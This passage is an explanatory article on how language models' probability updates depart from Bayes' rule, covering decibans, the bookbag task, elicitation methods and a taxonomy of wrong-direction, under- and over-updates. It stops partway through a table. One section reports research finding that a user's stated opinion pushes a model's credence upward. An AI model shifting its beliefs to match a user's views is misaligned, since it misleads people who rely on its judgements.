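# Wrong-direction, under-updating and over-updating: how language models depart from Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs

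## What counts as a correct belief update in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. People now ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, for judgements under uncertainty, such as how probable a diagnosis is after a test result or whether a forecast still holds after recent news. The model gives one probability before the new information and another after it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines which way the probability should move and how far. A model's probability can move in the wrong direction, or in the right direction but too little or too far.

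A *credence* is the probability that a person or a model assigns to a hypothesis. The *prior* is the credence before a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the credence after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, if a medical test comes back positive for 80% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who do not, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the disease.

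### Bayes' rule in odds and decibans

The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If one patient in ten has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A positive test multiplies them by 8, which gives 8 to 9, a posterior probability of 47%. Although the evidence was strong, the disease is still slightly less likely than not because it was rare to begin with.

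Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Odds and likelihood ratios can both be expressed in decibans, a unit from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, by taking ten times their base-10 logarithm. A piece of evidence adds the same number of decibans whatever the prior, and independent pieces add up. A likelihood ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, and a ratio of 10 is 10. A credence of 50% is 0 decibans, 91% is about 10, 99% about 20 and 99.9% about 30. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 91%, though the change in percentage points is much smaller.

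### The bookbag and the poker chips

The classic laboratory case is the bookbag-and-poker-chip task of Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. Edwards (1965) described an earlier run in a report to the US Air Force, *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*. Five students at the University of Michigan were given ten bags of 100 chips each. They knew how many bags held mostly red chips, how many held mostly blue, and the exact mix in each type. The experimenter chose one bag and showed them 20 draws from it, returning each chip before the next draw. After every draw, the students gave the probability that the bag held mostly red chips.

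If a bag's majority colour makes up a share p of its chips and the other colour a share q, each red chip drawn multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by p/q, and each blue chip divides them by p/q. A sequence of s red chips and f blue chips therefore has a likelihood ratio of (p/q)^(s − f). Suppose half the bags are 70% red and 30% blue, the other half are the reverse, and a draw yields eight red chips and four blue. Only the surplus of four reds matters. Each adds about 3.7 decibans of evidence, for a total of 14.7. This is a likelihood ratio of about 30, which gives a credence of 97% that the bag is mostly red.

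People often update less than Bayes' rule requires. When the correct answer was above 99.9%, Edwards's students gave between 80% and 90%. Starting from even odds, those answers reflect 6 to 9.5 decibans of evidence, but the chips supplied at least 30, so the students used at most a third of it. Phillips and Edwards called this conservatism. They found that it did not depend on the prior, stayed constant as chips accumulated, and shrank when each chip was less informative. In another of the 1965 experiments, subjects given nearly worthless evidence became more confident than Bayes' rule allowed.

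It is harder to say what the students were doing wrong. Raising every likelihood ratio to a power below one reproduces most of their answers. But, as Edwards observed, so does perfect use of Bayes' rule by someone who doubts the experimenter's description and treats the bags as closer to 50–50, so the answers alone can't show whether the students calculated badly or distrusted the description. The method of answering also mattered. In a follow-up with 70–30 bags, students who distributed 100 washers over two pegs behaved as if the mix were 55–45, compared with 56–44 for students who spoke their odds aloud and 57–43 for students who set a pointer on a logarithmic scale.

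### Getting a credence out of a model

Researchers have a wider choice of answering methods with a language model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three. First, a researcher can ask the model for a percentage. Second, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, its credence is about 95%. Third, the researcher can disregard the generated text and use the probability that the network computes for an answer token such as "True".

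Token probabilities must be adjusted before they can serve as credences. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence as the probability of assenting divided by the probability of either assenting or dissenting. If "yes" gets 0.54, "no" gets 0.06 and evasive replies get the rest, the credence is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. Models also favour some positions in a list of multiple-choice options, so Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, a test suite modelled on the bookbag task, cancel that bias by rotating the options through every position. No such correction works for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the probability of its first token does not measure the probability of its final answer (*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, 2026).

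A model's stated percentage and its token probability can disagree because they come from different steps. The model generates the percentage as text, and nothing in the network forces the string "75%" to match a probability of 0.75 on "yes". The stated percentage also varies from one round to the next. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between two rounds of stated confidence on the same question-answer pairs.

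Token probabilities are repeatable but depend heavily on the wording around them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The mean token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. If both numbers were credences, the odds would have risen about 16-fold (12 decibans) without any new evidence. A prior and a posterior can therefore be compared only if the evidence is the sole difference between their prompts.

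Repeated sampling also introduces a distortion, through a setting called temperature. The sampler divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so halving the temperature doubles the log odds between any two answer tokens. A model that updates exactly as it should at temperature 1 would appear, at 0.5, to update twice as far as it should. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all tokens at the temperature used in training, usually 1.

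Whether the prior and the posterior come from the same conversation also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' probabilities break the axioms of probability, as when a model gives 60% and 50% to two mutually exclusive outcomes. When each probability was requested in a separate chat, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A prior from one chat and a posterior from another may therefore not belong to a single coherent set of credences.

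Some researchers look inside the network instead. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained linear decoders to recover a model's beliefs about a traveller's preferences from its internal activations. In one model, which had learned from travellers' actual choices of flight, the decoded beliefs contained more information than the model's recommendations used. Quite different beliefs can also lead to the same recommendation, so choices that look Bayesian do not establish that the underlying beliefs are.

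### Where the correct posterior comes from

A measured posterior is right or wrong only relative to a *reference posterior*, the answer that the researchers treat as correct. The cleanest reference comes from a process that the experimenters built. In the coin task of Samanta and colleagues, every bias is equally likely at first, so after n heads in t flips the correct probability that the next flip is heads is (1 + n)/(2 + t). Seven heads in ten flips give 67%. Filbry and colleagues generate fictional classes of protein and put all the relevant distributions in the prompt. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) go further by training a language model from scratch on an artificial corpus and fitting a Bayesian model to the same corpus for comparison.

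A departure from such a reference shows a mistake only if the model and the reference had the same prior and the same information. They differ more often than one might expect. A reasoner who expects most coins to be nearly fair should stay closer to 50%. If that prior is worth 100 imaginary flips, half of them heads, the same seven heads in ten give an estimate of 52%. In another task from Samanta and colleagues, on film ratings, the model received only average ratings while the reference used their full distributions, so they treat the reference as an upper bound.

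The correct update also depends on how much the observer trusts the source, as it did with the bookbags. Suppose a prompt states that a coin lands heads with probability s. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) derives that a Bayesian should predict heads with probability rs + (1 − r)/2 if the source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. With s at 90% and r at 80%, that is 82%. An observer who trusts the source completely should predict 90% and never update, however many tails turn up.

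For most questions of interest, nobody knows the generating process, so researchers build the reference from the model's own probabilities. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask the model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, then compute the posterior it should give. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, do the same with token probabilities. Starting from the model's own beliefs makes sense because the right update depends on background beliefs, as Hase and colleagues illustrate with the raven paradox. If every raven so far has been black and the only unseen object left in the world turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is almost no evidence that all ravens are black.

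This method tests consistency. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a prior of 30%, and gives the evidence a probability of 80% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the consistent posterior is 63%. If the true ratio is only 2, the posterior should be 46%, and a model that answers 63% is consistent but wrong. A model that stated the same probabilities but moved only half as far in log odds would reach the correct 46%, even though that answer is inconsistent with what it stated.

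The reference can also be wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model asked directly for the log likelihood ratio of a piece of news gave inflated answers, often with the wrong sign. A good update would look reversed if it were compared with a reference that had the wrong sign.

Judging updates by later outcomes avoids both problems but detects errors poorly. In the bookbag example the correct credence is 97%, yet a reasoner who answers 100% will score better in 97 of every 100 runs. Averaged over all runs, the correct answer has the lower squared error, but only by about 0.001. Filbry and colleagues make the same point about models that collapse onto one hypothesis, which can beat the ideal Bayesian by luck on a single run but lose over many runs. A poor score also does not show whether the prior or the update was wrong.

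Where no formula gives the correct update, human judgment can serve as the reference. Samanta and colleagues use verdicts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is in the wrong in a personal dispute. They also retell the same dispute in different styles, because style should not alter the verdict. A model that departs from the vote disagrees with that community, but the community may have weighed the evidence incorrectly, and Edwards's students, for example, would have been a poor reference for the bookbag problem. People are probably better at judging the direction of an update than its size. To borrow an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's credence that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

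### Do models have credences at all?

The discussion so far assumes that a model has credences to measure. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has none. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by not being one. The internal states of a text predictor succeed when they help to predict the text, whether or not the text is true, so they are not beliefs even if they represent the world. They think further training that rewards truthful answers may give a model beliefs, and its credences at any one time ought then to obey the axioms of probability. They do not apply Bayes' rule to changes over time, because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. That last step seems the weakest, since people also get much of their evidence from text.

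Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they warn that even if models do, the usual methods might fail to track them. Hase and colleagues raise the possibility that a model simulates many different speakers, in which case a prior and a posterior might belong to different speakers.

We can judge a model's updates without first settling what inner states it has. Atwell and colleagues make this case most plainly, treating elicited probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and assuming nothing about inner states. If a model outputs 70%, hears only the user's opinion, and then outputs 95%, someone relying on it has the same problem whatever internal process produced the numbers. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) similarly tests whether a model's predictions behave in a Bayesian way without claiming that the model is Bayesian. Classifying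 an update requires only two measured probabilities and a reference posterior. The *update ratio* is the observed shift in log odds divided by the required shift.

The reply doesn't settle whether the measured number is related to how the model acts. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this about their token probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether stated probabilities are related to decisions in four medical settings. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis, asked for a clinical decision in a separate context, and checked whether the decision helped predict the patient's true condition once the stated probability was known. It did, so the decisions used information that the stated probabilities left out, though the strongest models left out little.

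## How is a single update classified by direction and size?

Written out in full, the formula for the update ratio is

update ratio = (log odds of reported posterior − log odds of prior) / (log odds of reference posterior − log odds of prior)

When the reference comes from Bayes' rule, the denominator is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and rearranging gives

reported odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(update ratio)

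The update ratio is therefore the power to which the model has in effect raised the likelihood ratio. At a ratio of 2, the model has updated as if it had counted the evidence twice. At −1, it has treated evidence for the hypothesis as equally strong evidence against it.

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a new bridge will open late. It then reads that the contractor has lost a supplier, and such news is three times as probable if the bridge will be late as if it will be on time. The odds go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, so the correct posterior is 43%. The model might answer in any of these ways:

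| Reported posterior | Shift in decibans | Update ratio | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −4.8 | −1 | Wrong-direction update |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | No update |
| 30% | +2.4 | 0.5 | Under-update |
| 43% | +4.8 | 1 | Correct update |
| 69% | +9.5 | 2 | Over-update |
| 98% | +23.9 | 5 | Extreme over-update |

An update's direction is measured from the prior, not from 50%. The news here should raise the probability of a late opening, but the correct answer is still below 50%. If the prior had been 95% and the model had dropped to 90% on the same news, the update would be in the wrong direction, even though the model's forecast of a delay would probably turn out to be right. When evidence counts against a hypothesis, the required shift and an update in the right direction are both negative, so their ratio is still positive and the same bands apply.

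A ratio of exactly 0 is better kept separate from under-updates, because a model can produce it by ignoring the news or repeating its last answer, rather than by giving the evidence too little weight. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) instead treats it as the limiting case of an under-update. People also often leave their beliefs unchanged. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025), 41 of 118 students never changed their credence in one half of an experiment.

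An over-update is extreme only if it ends near certainty while the reference posterior is well short of it, so the update ratio alone also can't show whether an over-update is extreme. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 3, an update ratio of 5 would take the model from 20% to only 29%, when the correct answer is 22%.

### Log odds and percentage points

Much of the research on people measures shifts in percentage points instead of log odds. The two measures give similar results in the middle of the range. For example, the answer of 30% covers 45% of the required distance in percentage points and 50% in log odds.

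Near certainty, probability and log odds can give very different measures of the same error. For example, if the prior is 99% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the correct posterior is 99.9%. A model that answers 99.99% has moved 0.99 percentage points instead of 0.90, an overshoot of only a tenth. In log odds, it has moved 20 decibans instead of 10, twice as far as it should have. Its answer implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, when the correct chance is about 1 in 1,000.

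Measuring updates in percentage points also limits how large an over-update can appear. In the bookbag example of eight red chips and four blue, the prior was 50% and the correct posterior was 97%, so even a model that jumped to complete certainty would have moved only 1.06 times as far as it should. Stronger evidence leaves less room between the correct answer and certainty, so comparisons in percentage points tend to make under-updating look like the larger problem.

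Log odds also have a drawback, because they are infinite at 0% and 100%. Chan and colleagues dropped every observation with an undefined logarithm from their log-odds regression, which left 2,093, compared with 2,360 in their percentage-point regression. Dropping answers of 100% is risky in a study of over-updating, because some of them are over-updates. A researcher can instead cap such answers at, for example, 99.9% and treat the resulting ratio as a minimum. Rounding also matters more near 0% and 100%. Rounding 99.4% to 99% lowers the log odds by 2.2 decibans, while rounding 43.4% to 43% lowers them by less than 0.1.

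The result also depends on whether the formula uses the stated prior or the model's own. Suppose the prompt states that 20% of such bridges open late, but the model reports a prior of 30% and then, after the news, 43%. Measured from the stated base rate, its update ratio is 1, because its high prior and its under-updating cancel out. Measured from its own prior, the correct posterior is 56% and the ratio is 0.5. Chan and colleagues start from the prior that each student reported, because the students saw the true prior only as a grid of black and white squares, sometimes for a quarter of a second. This avoids counting an error in the prior as an error in the update.

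### Neutral evidence and very small shifts

If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, the required shift is zero, so the update ratio, which divides by that shift, is undefined. Any movement is a spurious update and is most naturally measured by the shift itself. If the model learns only what colour the bridge will be and goes from 20% to 30%, it has moved 2.3 decibans, as if the colour had a likelihood ratio of 1.7.

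Language models can change their answers after reading irrelevant text. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had models answer survey questions in the role of American voters before and after a policy briefing. They classified the changes as match, overshoot, reversal or rigidity by comparing them with those of real voters. As a control, they replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both still shifted by 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 10 towards a kinder view of the opposing party. Wali and Tayyab call this overshoot because real voters had moved the same way, but less far, after the real briefing. Under Bayes' rule it is a spurious update, because an article on pasta is no evidence about either party. Part of a model's shift after real evidence may therefore be one that any text would have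 caused.

Pieces of evidence can also cancel out even though each one should change the model's credence. Suppose the model reads about the lost supplier and then about a newly hired crew, which is three times as probable if the bridge will be on time. Together, the two items should leave the model where it began, at 20%. If it gives the first item full weight and the second only half, it ends at 30%. Measuring only the starting and final credences would show a spurious update, while measuring the credence after each item would show a correct update followed by an under-update.

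Overlapping evidence can also distort the update ratio. If two newspapers report the same lost supplier, multiplying their likelihood ratios, 3 by 3, counts the news twice and gives a reference posterior of 69%. A model that sensibly stays at 43% after the second article would then appear to have an update ratio of 0.5. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* corrects for this in its formula for updating on a series of observations, which adds up the log likelihood ratios and multiplies the sum by a factor that can be set below 1. That factor is in effect an update ratio that the forecaster chooses deliberately, and in the newspaper example a value below 1 improves the forecast.

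Measured credences are also noisy, so classifying a shift requires some tolerance. Suppose the model's answer varies by two percentage points when it sees the same question again, so that a prior of 20% might be measured as 18% or 22%. This is an error of just over half a deciban in either direction. It changes the update ratio by only about 0.1 when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, but by about 1.3 when the likelihood ratio is 1.1, which is enough to make a correct update look reversed or more than twice as large as it should be. For weak evidence, it is therefore safer to report the shift with its margin of error than to compute the ratio, which would mean dividing by a number close to zero.

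The width of the tolerance band should come from repeated measurements of the same model. Wali and Tayyab classify DeepSeek V3 as rigid because its average shift was 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The band should also have a constant width in log odds. A band of two percentage points either side of 43% is less than one deciban wide, while the same band around 99% runs from 97%, or 15 decibans, to certainty, which makes it infinitely wide in log odds.

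### Three or more hypotheses

So far there has been one hypothesis and its negation, so whatever one gains the other loses. With three or more, a hypothesis can fit the evidence fairly well and still lose probability. Bayes' rule in this case is

posterior = prior × likelihood / average likelihood

where the likelihood is the probability of the evidence under a given hypothesis, and the average weights each likelihood by the prior of its hypothesis. A hypothesis gains only if its likelihood is above that average.

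Suppose a power cut has three possible causes, with priors of 50% for a storm, 30% for faulty equipment and 20% for an overload. An engineer reports that only one street has lost power, which has a probability of 0.2 after a storm, 0.5 after an equipment fault and 0.3 after an overload. The average likelihood is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.31. The correct posteriors are therefore 32% for the storm, 48% for the equipment and 19% for the overload.

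Now let a model answer 30%, 40% and 30%. Treating each cause in turn as the hypothesis and the other two together as its negation gives three different verdicts:

| Cause | Prior | Correct posterior | Model's answer | Update ratio | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 50% | 32% | 30% | 1.1 | Slight over-update |
| Equipment | 30% | 48% | 40% | 0.6 | Under-update |
| Overload | 20% | 19% | 30% | −13 | Wrong-direction update |

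No single label describes this answer. The ratio of −13 should also be interpreted carefully, because the evidence was almost neutral about the overload and required a shift of less than a fifth of a deciban. The model did make a mistake, but "moved 2.3 decibans when almost no movement was due" describes it better than the ratio does.

The direction of an update can even depend on which alternatives a hypothesis is compared with. The report is more likely under an overload (0.3) than under a storm (0.2), so the odds of an overload against a storm should rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The overload's overall probability should still fall, because the report favors an equipment fault more than either of them. The model put the odds of an overload against a storm at 1, so it over-updated on the overload relative to the storm, with a ratio of 2.3, but moved in the wrong direction relative to all the alternatives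 together.

An advantage of pairwise odds is that the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses does not depend on which other hypotheses are being considered. If a model gave all its evidence half the proper weight, every pairwise update ratio would be 0.5. In this example, that model would answer 41%, 39% and 20.1%. Its credence in an overload would rise very slightly when it should fall, so the update would count as wrong-direction in the one-against-the-rest comparison, even though the model's only error was to give the evidence too little weight. One number can describe the whole update only if the pairwise ratios agree. They do not agree for the answer of 30%, 40% and 30%, where they are 0.9, 2.3 and −0.2.

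Economists have handled the problem in two ways. The first comes from *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024), which examines which errors are harmful. It treats a set of credences as a point in space and draws a straight line from the prior through the Bayesian posterior. Someone who stops short of the posterior underreacts, and someone who continues past it along the line overreacts. Every answer lies on the line when there are two hypotheses, but most do not when there are three, and an answer off the line fits neither definition. The 30%, 40% and 30% above is off the line. Strictly speaking, the answer from the model that gave all its evidence half weight is too, because scaling the log odds traces a curve.

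Ba and colleagues reduce the credences to one expected value, partly because measures that use the full distribution cannot always rank two posteriors. In their experiments each hypothesis is a bag with a known share of red balls, so the expected share is a natural summary. By this measure, people mostly underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but the majority overreacted once there were three.

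When hypotheses have no natural order, the classification of an update depends on the numbers assigned to them. The power company might, for example, care about the cost of repairs. If a storm costs £1,000, an equipment fault £2,000 and an overload £3,000, the expected cost should rise from £1,700 to £1,871. The model's credences imply £2,000, so it over-updates, with a change 1.75 times the required size. If the costs of the storm and the equipment fault are swapped, the expected cost should fall from £1,900 to £1,710, but the model's figure stays at £1,900, which is no update at all. If the storm costs £1,000, the overload £2,000 and the equipment fault £3,000, the model under-updates, making 83% of the required change. An expected value is a good summary if a single quantity matters for the decision, but it does not show how the model handled each hypothesis.

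### How other schemes divide the same answers

Many established measures show only whether a person moved far enough. For example, Phillips and Edwards's definition of conservatism does not cover shifts in the wrong direction.

Chan and colleagues showed each student a ten-by-ten grid in which the share of white squares was the prior probability that a randomly chosen square was white. A computer test, 60% accurate for some students and 80% for others, then reported the colour of the chosen square. Their "over-update" is how many percentage points the student's posterior went past the Bayesian one, counted in the direction of the evidence. Dividing it by the size of the required shift gives their "over-update-ratio". This equals an update ratio, measured in percentage points, minus one, so it is 0 for a correct update and −1 for no update.

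An under-update and a reversed update therefore both get a negative score. In the bridge example, 30% scores −0.55 and 8% scores −1.54. Individual answers can still be told apart, because only reversed updates score below −1, but an average doesn't show how many there were of each. When the students had only glimpsed the grid, the mean ratio was −0.49, as if everyone had moved about half the required distance. The mean would be nearly the same if 27% of answers had moved the full distance the wrong way and the rest had been almost perfect. About 27% of the answers did move the wrong way, by varying amounts. Chan and colleagues repeated their analysis without those answers and found similar results, so giving both errors a negative score does not seem to have created their main finding, that students updated less when they were more confident of the prior. Another study that used the same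 measure would need the same check.

The ratio of Ba and colleagues has the same zero point, but they define wrong-direction reaction as a separate class from the start. They also explain that the formula must keep the sign, because a measure built from absolute distances would give the same score to equal movements in opposite directions. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, also treats reversed updates separately and calls them the "backfire effect". Its proof that a person who overreacts to surprises also overreacts to information in general depends on the assumption that there is no backfire.

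Research on language models can also give wrong-direction updates and under-updates the same label. Atwell and colleagues classify updates by whether the model's posterior is above or below the Bayesian one, so 30% and 8% both count as under-updates. When a user's stated opinion pushed the model's credence up, the error of over-updates increased and, with one exception, the error of under-updates fell. They describe the second result as an accidental correction of a model that was too stubborn. But an upward push would also reduce the error of a model that had moved the wrong way, so the improvement alone does not show that the model had moved the right way but too little.

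Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, use a finer scheme with five types of update. They asked 4,800 people to estimate a percentage, such as the share of assisted-living residents who have dementia, showed them survey data and asked again. Participants within 2% of the correct posterior were "near normative". Those who "overweighted the prior" had under-updated, and those who "updated away from data" had moved the wrong way. The scheme divides over-updates into two types by whether the new estimate stopped short of the survey figure or "overshot" it.

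This division makes sense for estimates of a quantity. Any weighted average of a prior estimate and a survey result falls between the two, so a person who gives the survey too much weight can reach its figure but not pass it. Overshooting the figure must have another cause. It was most common among participants who read how many times more information the survey contained than their prior beliefs, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these participants may have overcorrected through rough mental arithmetic.

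The 2% window can hide an over-update. For example, someone might guess that 10% of residents have dementia, with about as much confidence as a sample of ten residents would justify, and then learn that 420 out of 1,000 have it. The correct estimate is 41.7% and the survey figure is 42%, so a person who discards the prior entirely still counts as near normative. Kim and colleagues also classified the spread of each person's beliefs separately from their centre, and most of the error was in the spread. Most participants had the centre about right but remained more uncertain than they should have been.

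These labels describe single updates, and the same reasoner's updates can receive different labels. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in the laboratory and in betting and financial markets. Chan and colleagues put the switch from overreaction to underreaction in the laboratory results at a test accuracy of about 60%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

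Even the direction can change without any change in how a person reasons. Chan and colleagues fitted their data with a model from the economist David Grether (1980), which puts a separate power on the evidence and on the prior:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^α × (prior odds)^β

Bayes' rule sets both powers to 1. A value of β below 1 is base-rate neglect, which moves every answer towards 50% whatever the evidence. For students who had only glimpsed the grid and used the 60% test, α was estimated at 0.63 and β at 0.75. A student with those values and a prior of 20% would go to 31% after a positive result instead of the correct 27%, an over-update with a ratio of 1.5. After a negative result, the same student would go to 21% instead of the correct 14%. This update is in the wrong direction because neglecting the base rate raises the credence slightly more than the evidence lowers it.

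Ba and colleagues found that wrong-direction reactions were nearly three times as common when the evidence favoured the hypothesis that was already more likely as when it favoured the less likely one. A wrong-direction reaction therefore does not prove that someone misread which hypothesis the evidence favoured.

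## Why is an extreme over-update a different failure from a reversed update?

In the bridge example, 98% and 8% are both poor answers when the correct posterior is 43%. A model that answers 98% has correctly raised the probability of a late opening in response to the news, whereas a model that answers 8% has lowered it. Although 98% is further from 43% than 8% is, updating in the right direction matters much more as evidence accumulates.

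### Many signals and one multiplier

Suppose a model multiplies every log likelihood ratio by the same number c, so that c is an update ratio that stays constant from one signal to the next. After any number of independent signals,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + c × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

Now let 20 inspectors independently predict whether the bridge will open late or on time. Each is right three times in four, so a prediction of "late" has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a prediction of "on time" has a ratio of 1/3. Fifteen predict "late" and five predict "on time", which is the most likely split if the bridge will in fact be late. The five cancel five of the fifteen and leave a surplus of ten, each worth 4.8 decibans. From a prior of 20%, the model ends here:

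| c | Credence in a late opening after 20 predictions |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 99.9999% |
| 1 | 99.993% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.1% |
| −1 | 0.0004% |

At a c of 0.1, the model needs all 20 predictions to move as far as one should have moved it, but it still moves in the right direction. If the bridge will be late, each prediction adds 2.4 decibans of evidence on average (three quarters of 4.8 minus one quarter of 4.8), so the total grows without limit and any positive c moves the credence towards 100%. If the bridge will be on time, the average is −2.4 and the credence moves towards 0%. With a negative c, the credence moves towards the wrong answer in both cases, and more evidence makes the model more confident in it.

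Anyone who knows c can recover the correct posterior by dividing the model's shift by c. The answer of 98% is a shift of 23.9 decibans, and a fifth of that shift gives the correct posterior of 43%. The same division works when c is −1, so a reversed update is no harder to correct than an over-update if c is known exactly. Only a c of 0 can't be corrected, because the answer then doesn't depend on the evidence. The two failures differ in how much a person can learn from the shift without knowing c. If c is certain to be positive, the direction of each shift shows whether the evidence should raise or lower the probability, but if even the sign of c is in doubt, the shift is no use.

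The two failures also have different causes. In an over-update, the model gives the evidence too much weight, while in a reversal it has usually attached the evidence to the wrong hypothesis, for example by missing a "not". Giving a misread sentence less weight does not correct the reading. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* offers some evidence of this limit. A model scored how typical each batch of search results would be if an event were going to happen and if it were not. The log of the ratio between the two scores served as the evidence in the formula above. Several ways of eliciting the scores worked best when this log ratio was multiplied by 0.35. For one that included the full search history, the best multiplier was 0, so the forecasts were better without the scores. One would expect this if the scores pointed the wrong way almost as often as the right way.

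### When the multiplier varies

The long-run result depends on c being the same for every signal. Suppose a model gives full weight to predictions of "late" but only a fifth of the proper weight to predictions of "on time". It never moves in the wrong direction or too far. Yet if the bridge will be on time, a quarter of the inspectors still predict "late", and the model's log odds of a delay rise by an average of 0.5 decibans per prediction. Given enough inspectors, the model will become certain that the bridge will be late, even though it will be on time.

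Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010) proved general results of this sort in *Non-Bayesian Learning*. In their model, an agent's new credence is a weighted average of the old credence and the Bayesian posterior, and a negative weight on the old credence produces an over-update. An agent who under-updates eventually forecasts accurately if the agent initially gave the truth some probability and the weight does not depend on the latest observation. If the weight does depend on the latest observation, even an under-updater can settle on a falsehood, as in the example of the inspectors. An agent who over-updates strongly enough can settle on a falsehood even with a constant weight. They originally claimed to prove that the probability of this was above one half in their example, but a later correction established only that it is greater than zero.

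Their result on over-updating seems to contradict the table, where a c of 5 led to the truth, but the two measure over-updating on different scales. Over-updating by a constant factor in percentage points is lopsided in log odds. Suppose the credence in a late opening has fallen to 1%, and the model moves 1.49 times the required number of percentage points. A prediction of "late" takes it to 3.9% instead of 2.9%, an update ratio of 1.3 in log odds. A prediction of "on time" takes it to 0.01% instead of 0.34%, a ratio of 4.2. If the bridge will be late, three predictions in four are "late", but the fourth lowers the log odds by more than those three raise them.

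Over-updating can also prevent a belief from settling. In an example from *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), an event happens two thirds of the time, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it happens nine times in ten or one time in ten. Each time the agent updates, its credence moves slightly more than twice as many percentage points as it should, within limits of 1% and 99%. Two non-occurrences in a row can then take its credence in the first hypothesis from 99% to 1%, and its beliefs swing back and forth. If the agent instead multiplied each update in log odds by a constant c, it would eventually settle on nine in ten, the hypothesis closer to the truth, for any positive c.

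Language models don't have a constant multiplier either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B made updates of about the right size early in a repeated game and smaller ones later. Such a decline slows learning but doesn't reverse it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested the long run more directly by showing models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asking for a probability after each. Judged by how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, every model's updates were too large, in one case about eightfold. But the average update went the right way, and every model's credence in the correct answer rose as results accumulated. This is what a positive multiplier would produce, although random noise in the updates would also make them look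 too large by this measure.

A real model probably reverses only some of its updates. If it reverses one in five, whichever way the evidence points, and gets the rest exactly right, it still moves towards the truth at 60% of the correct speed. If the reversed updates are also five times too large, they outweigh the correct ones and the model moves towards the falsehood. Extreme over-updating is therefore most dangerous in a model that sometimes updates in the wrong direction.

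### One extreme over-update can cost more

Someone who acts on a single answer gets no benefit from the long run. A standard measure of the cost is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, expressed in nats. It is 0 for a certain and correct answer, and it grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The table shows the expected loss after the news about the supplier, when the true chance of a late opening is 43%. The last column shows the expected loss after 20 inspectors instead, averaged over everything they might predict:

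| Update | Update ratio | Expected loss after the news | Expected loss after 20 inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Half size | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| None | 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Double | 2 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
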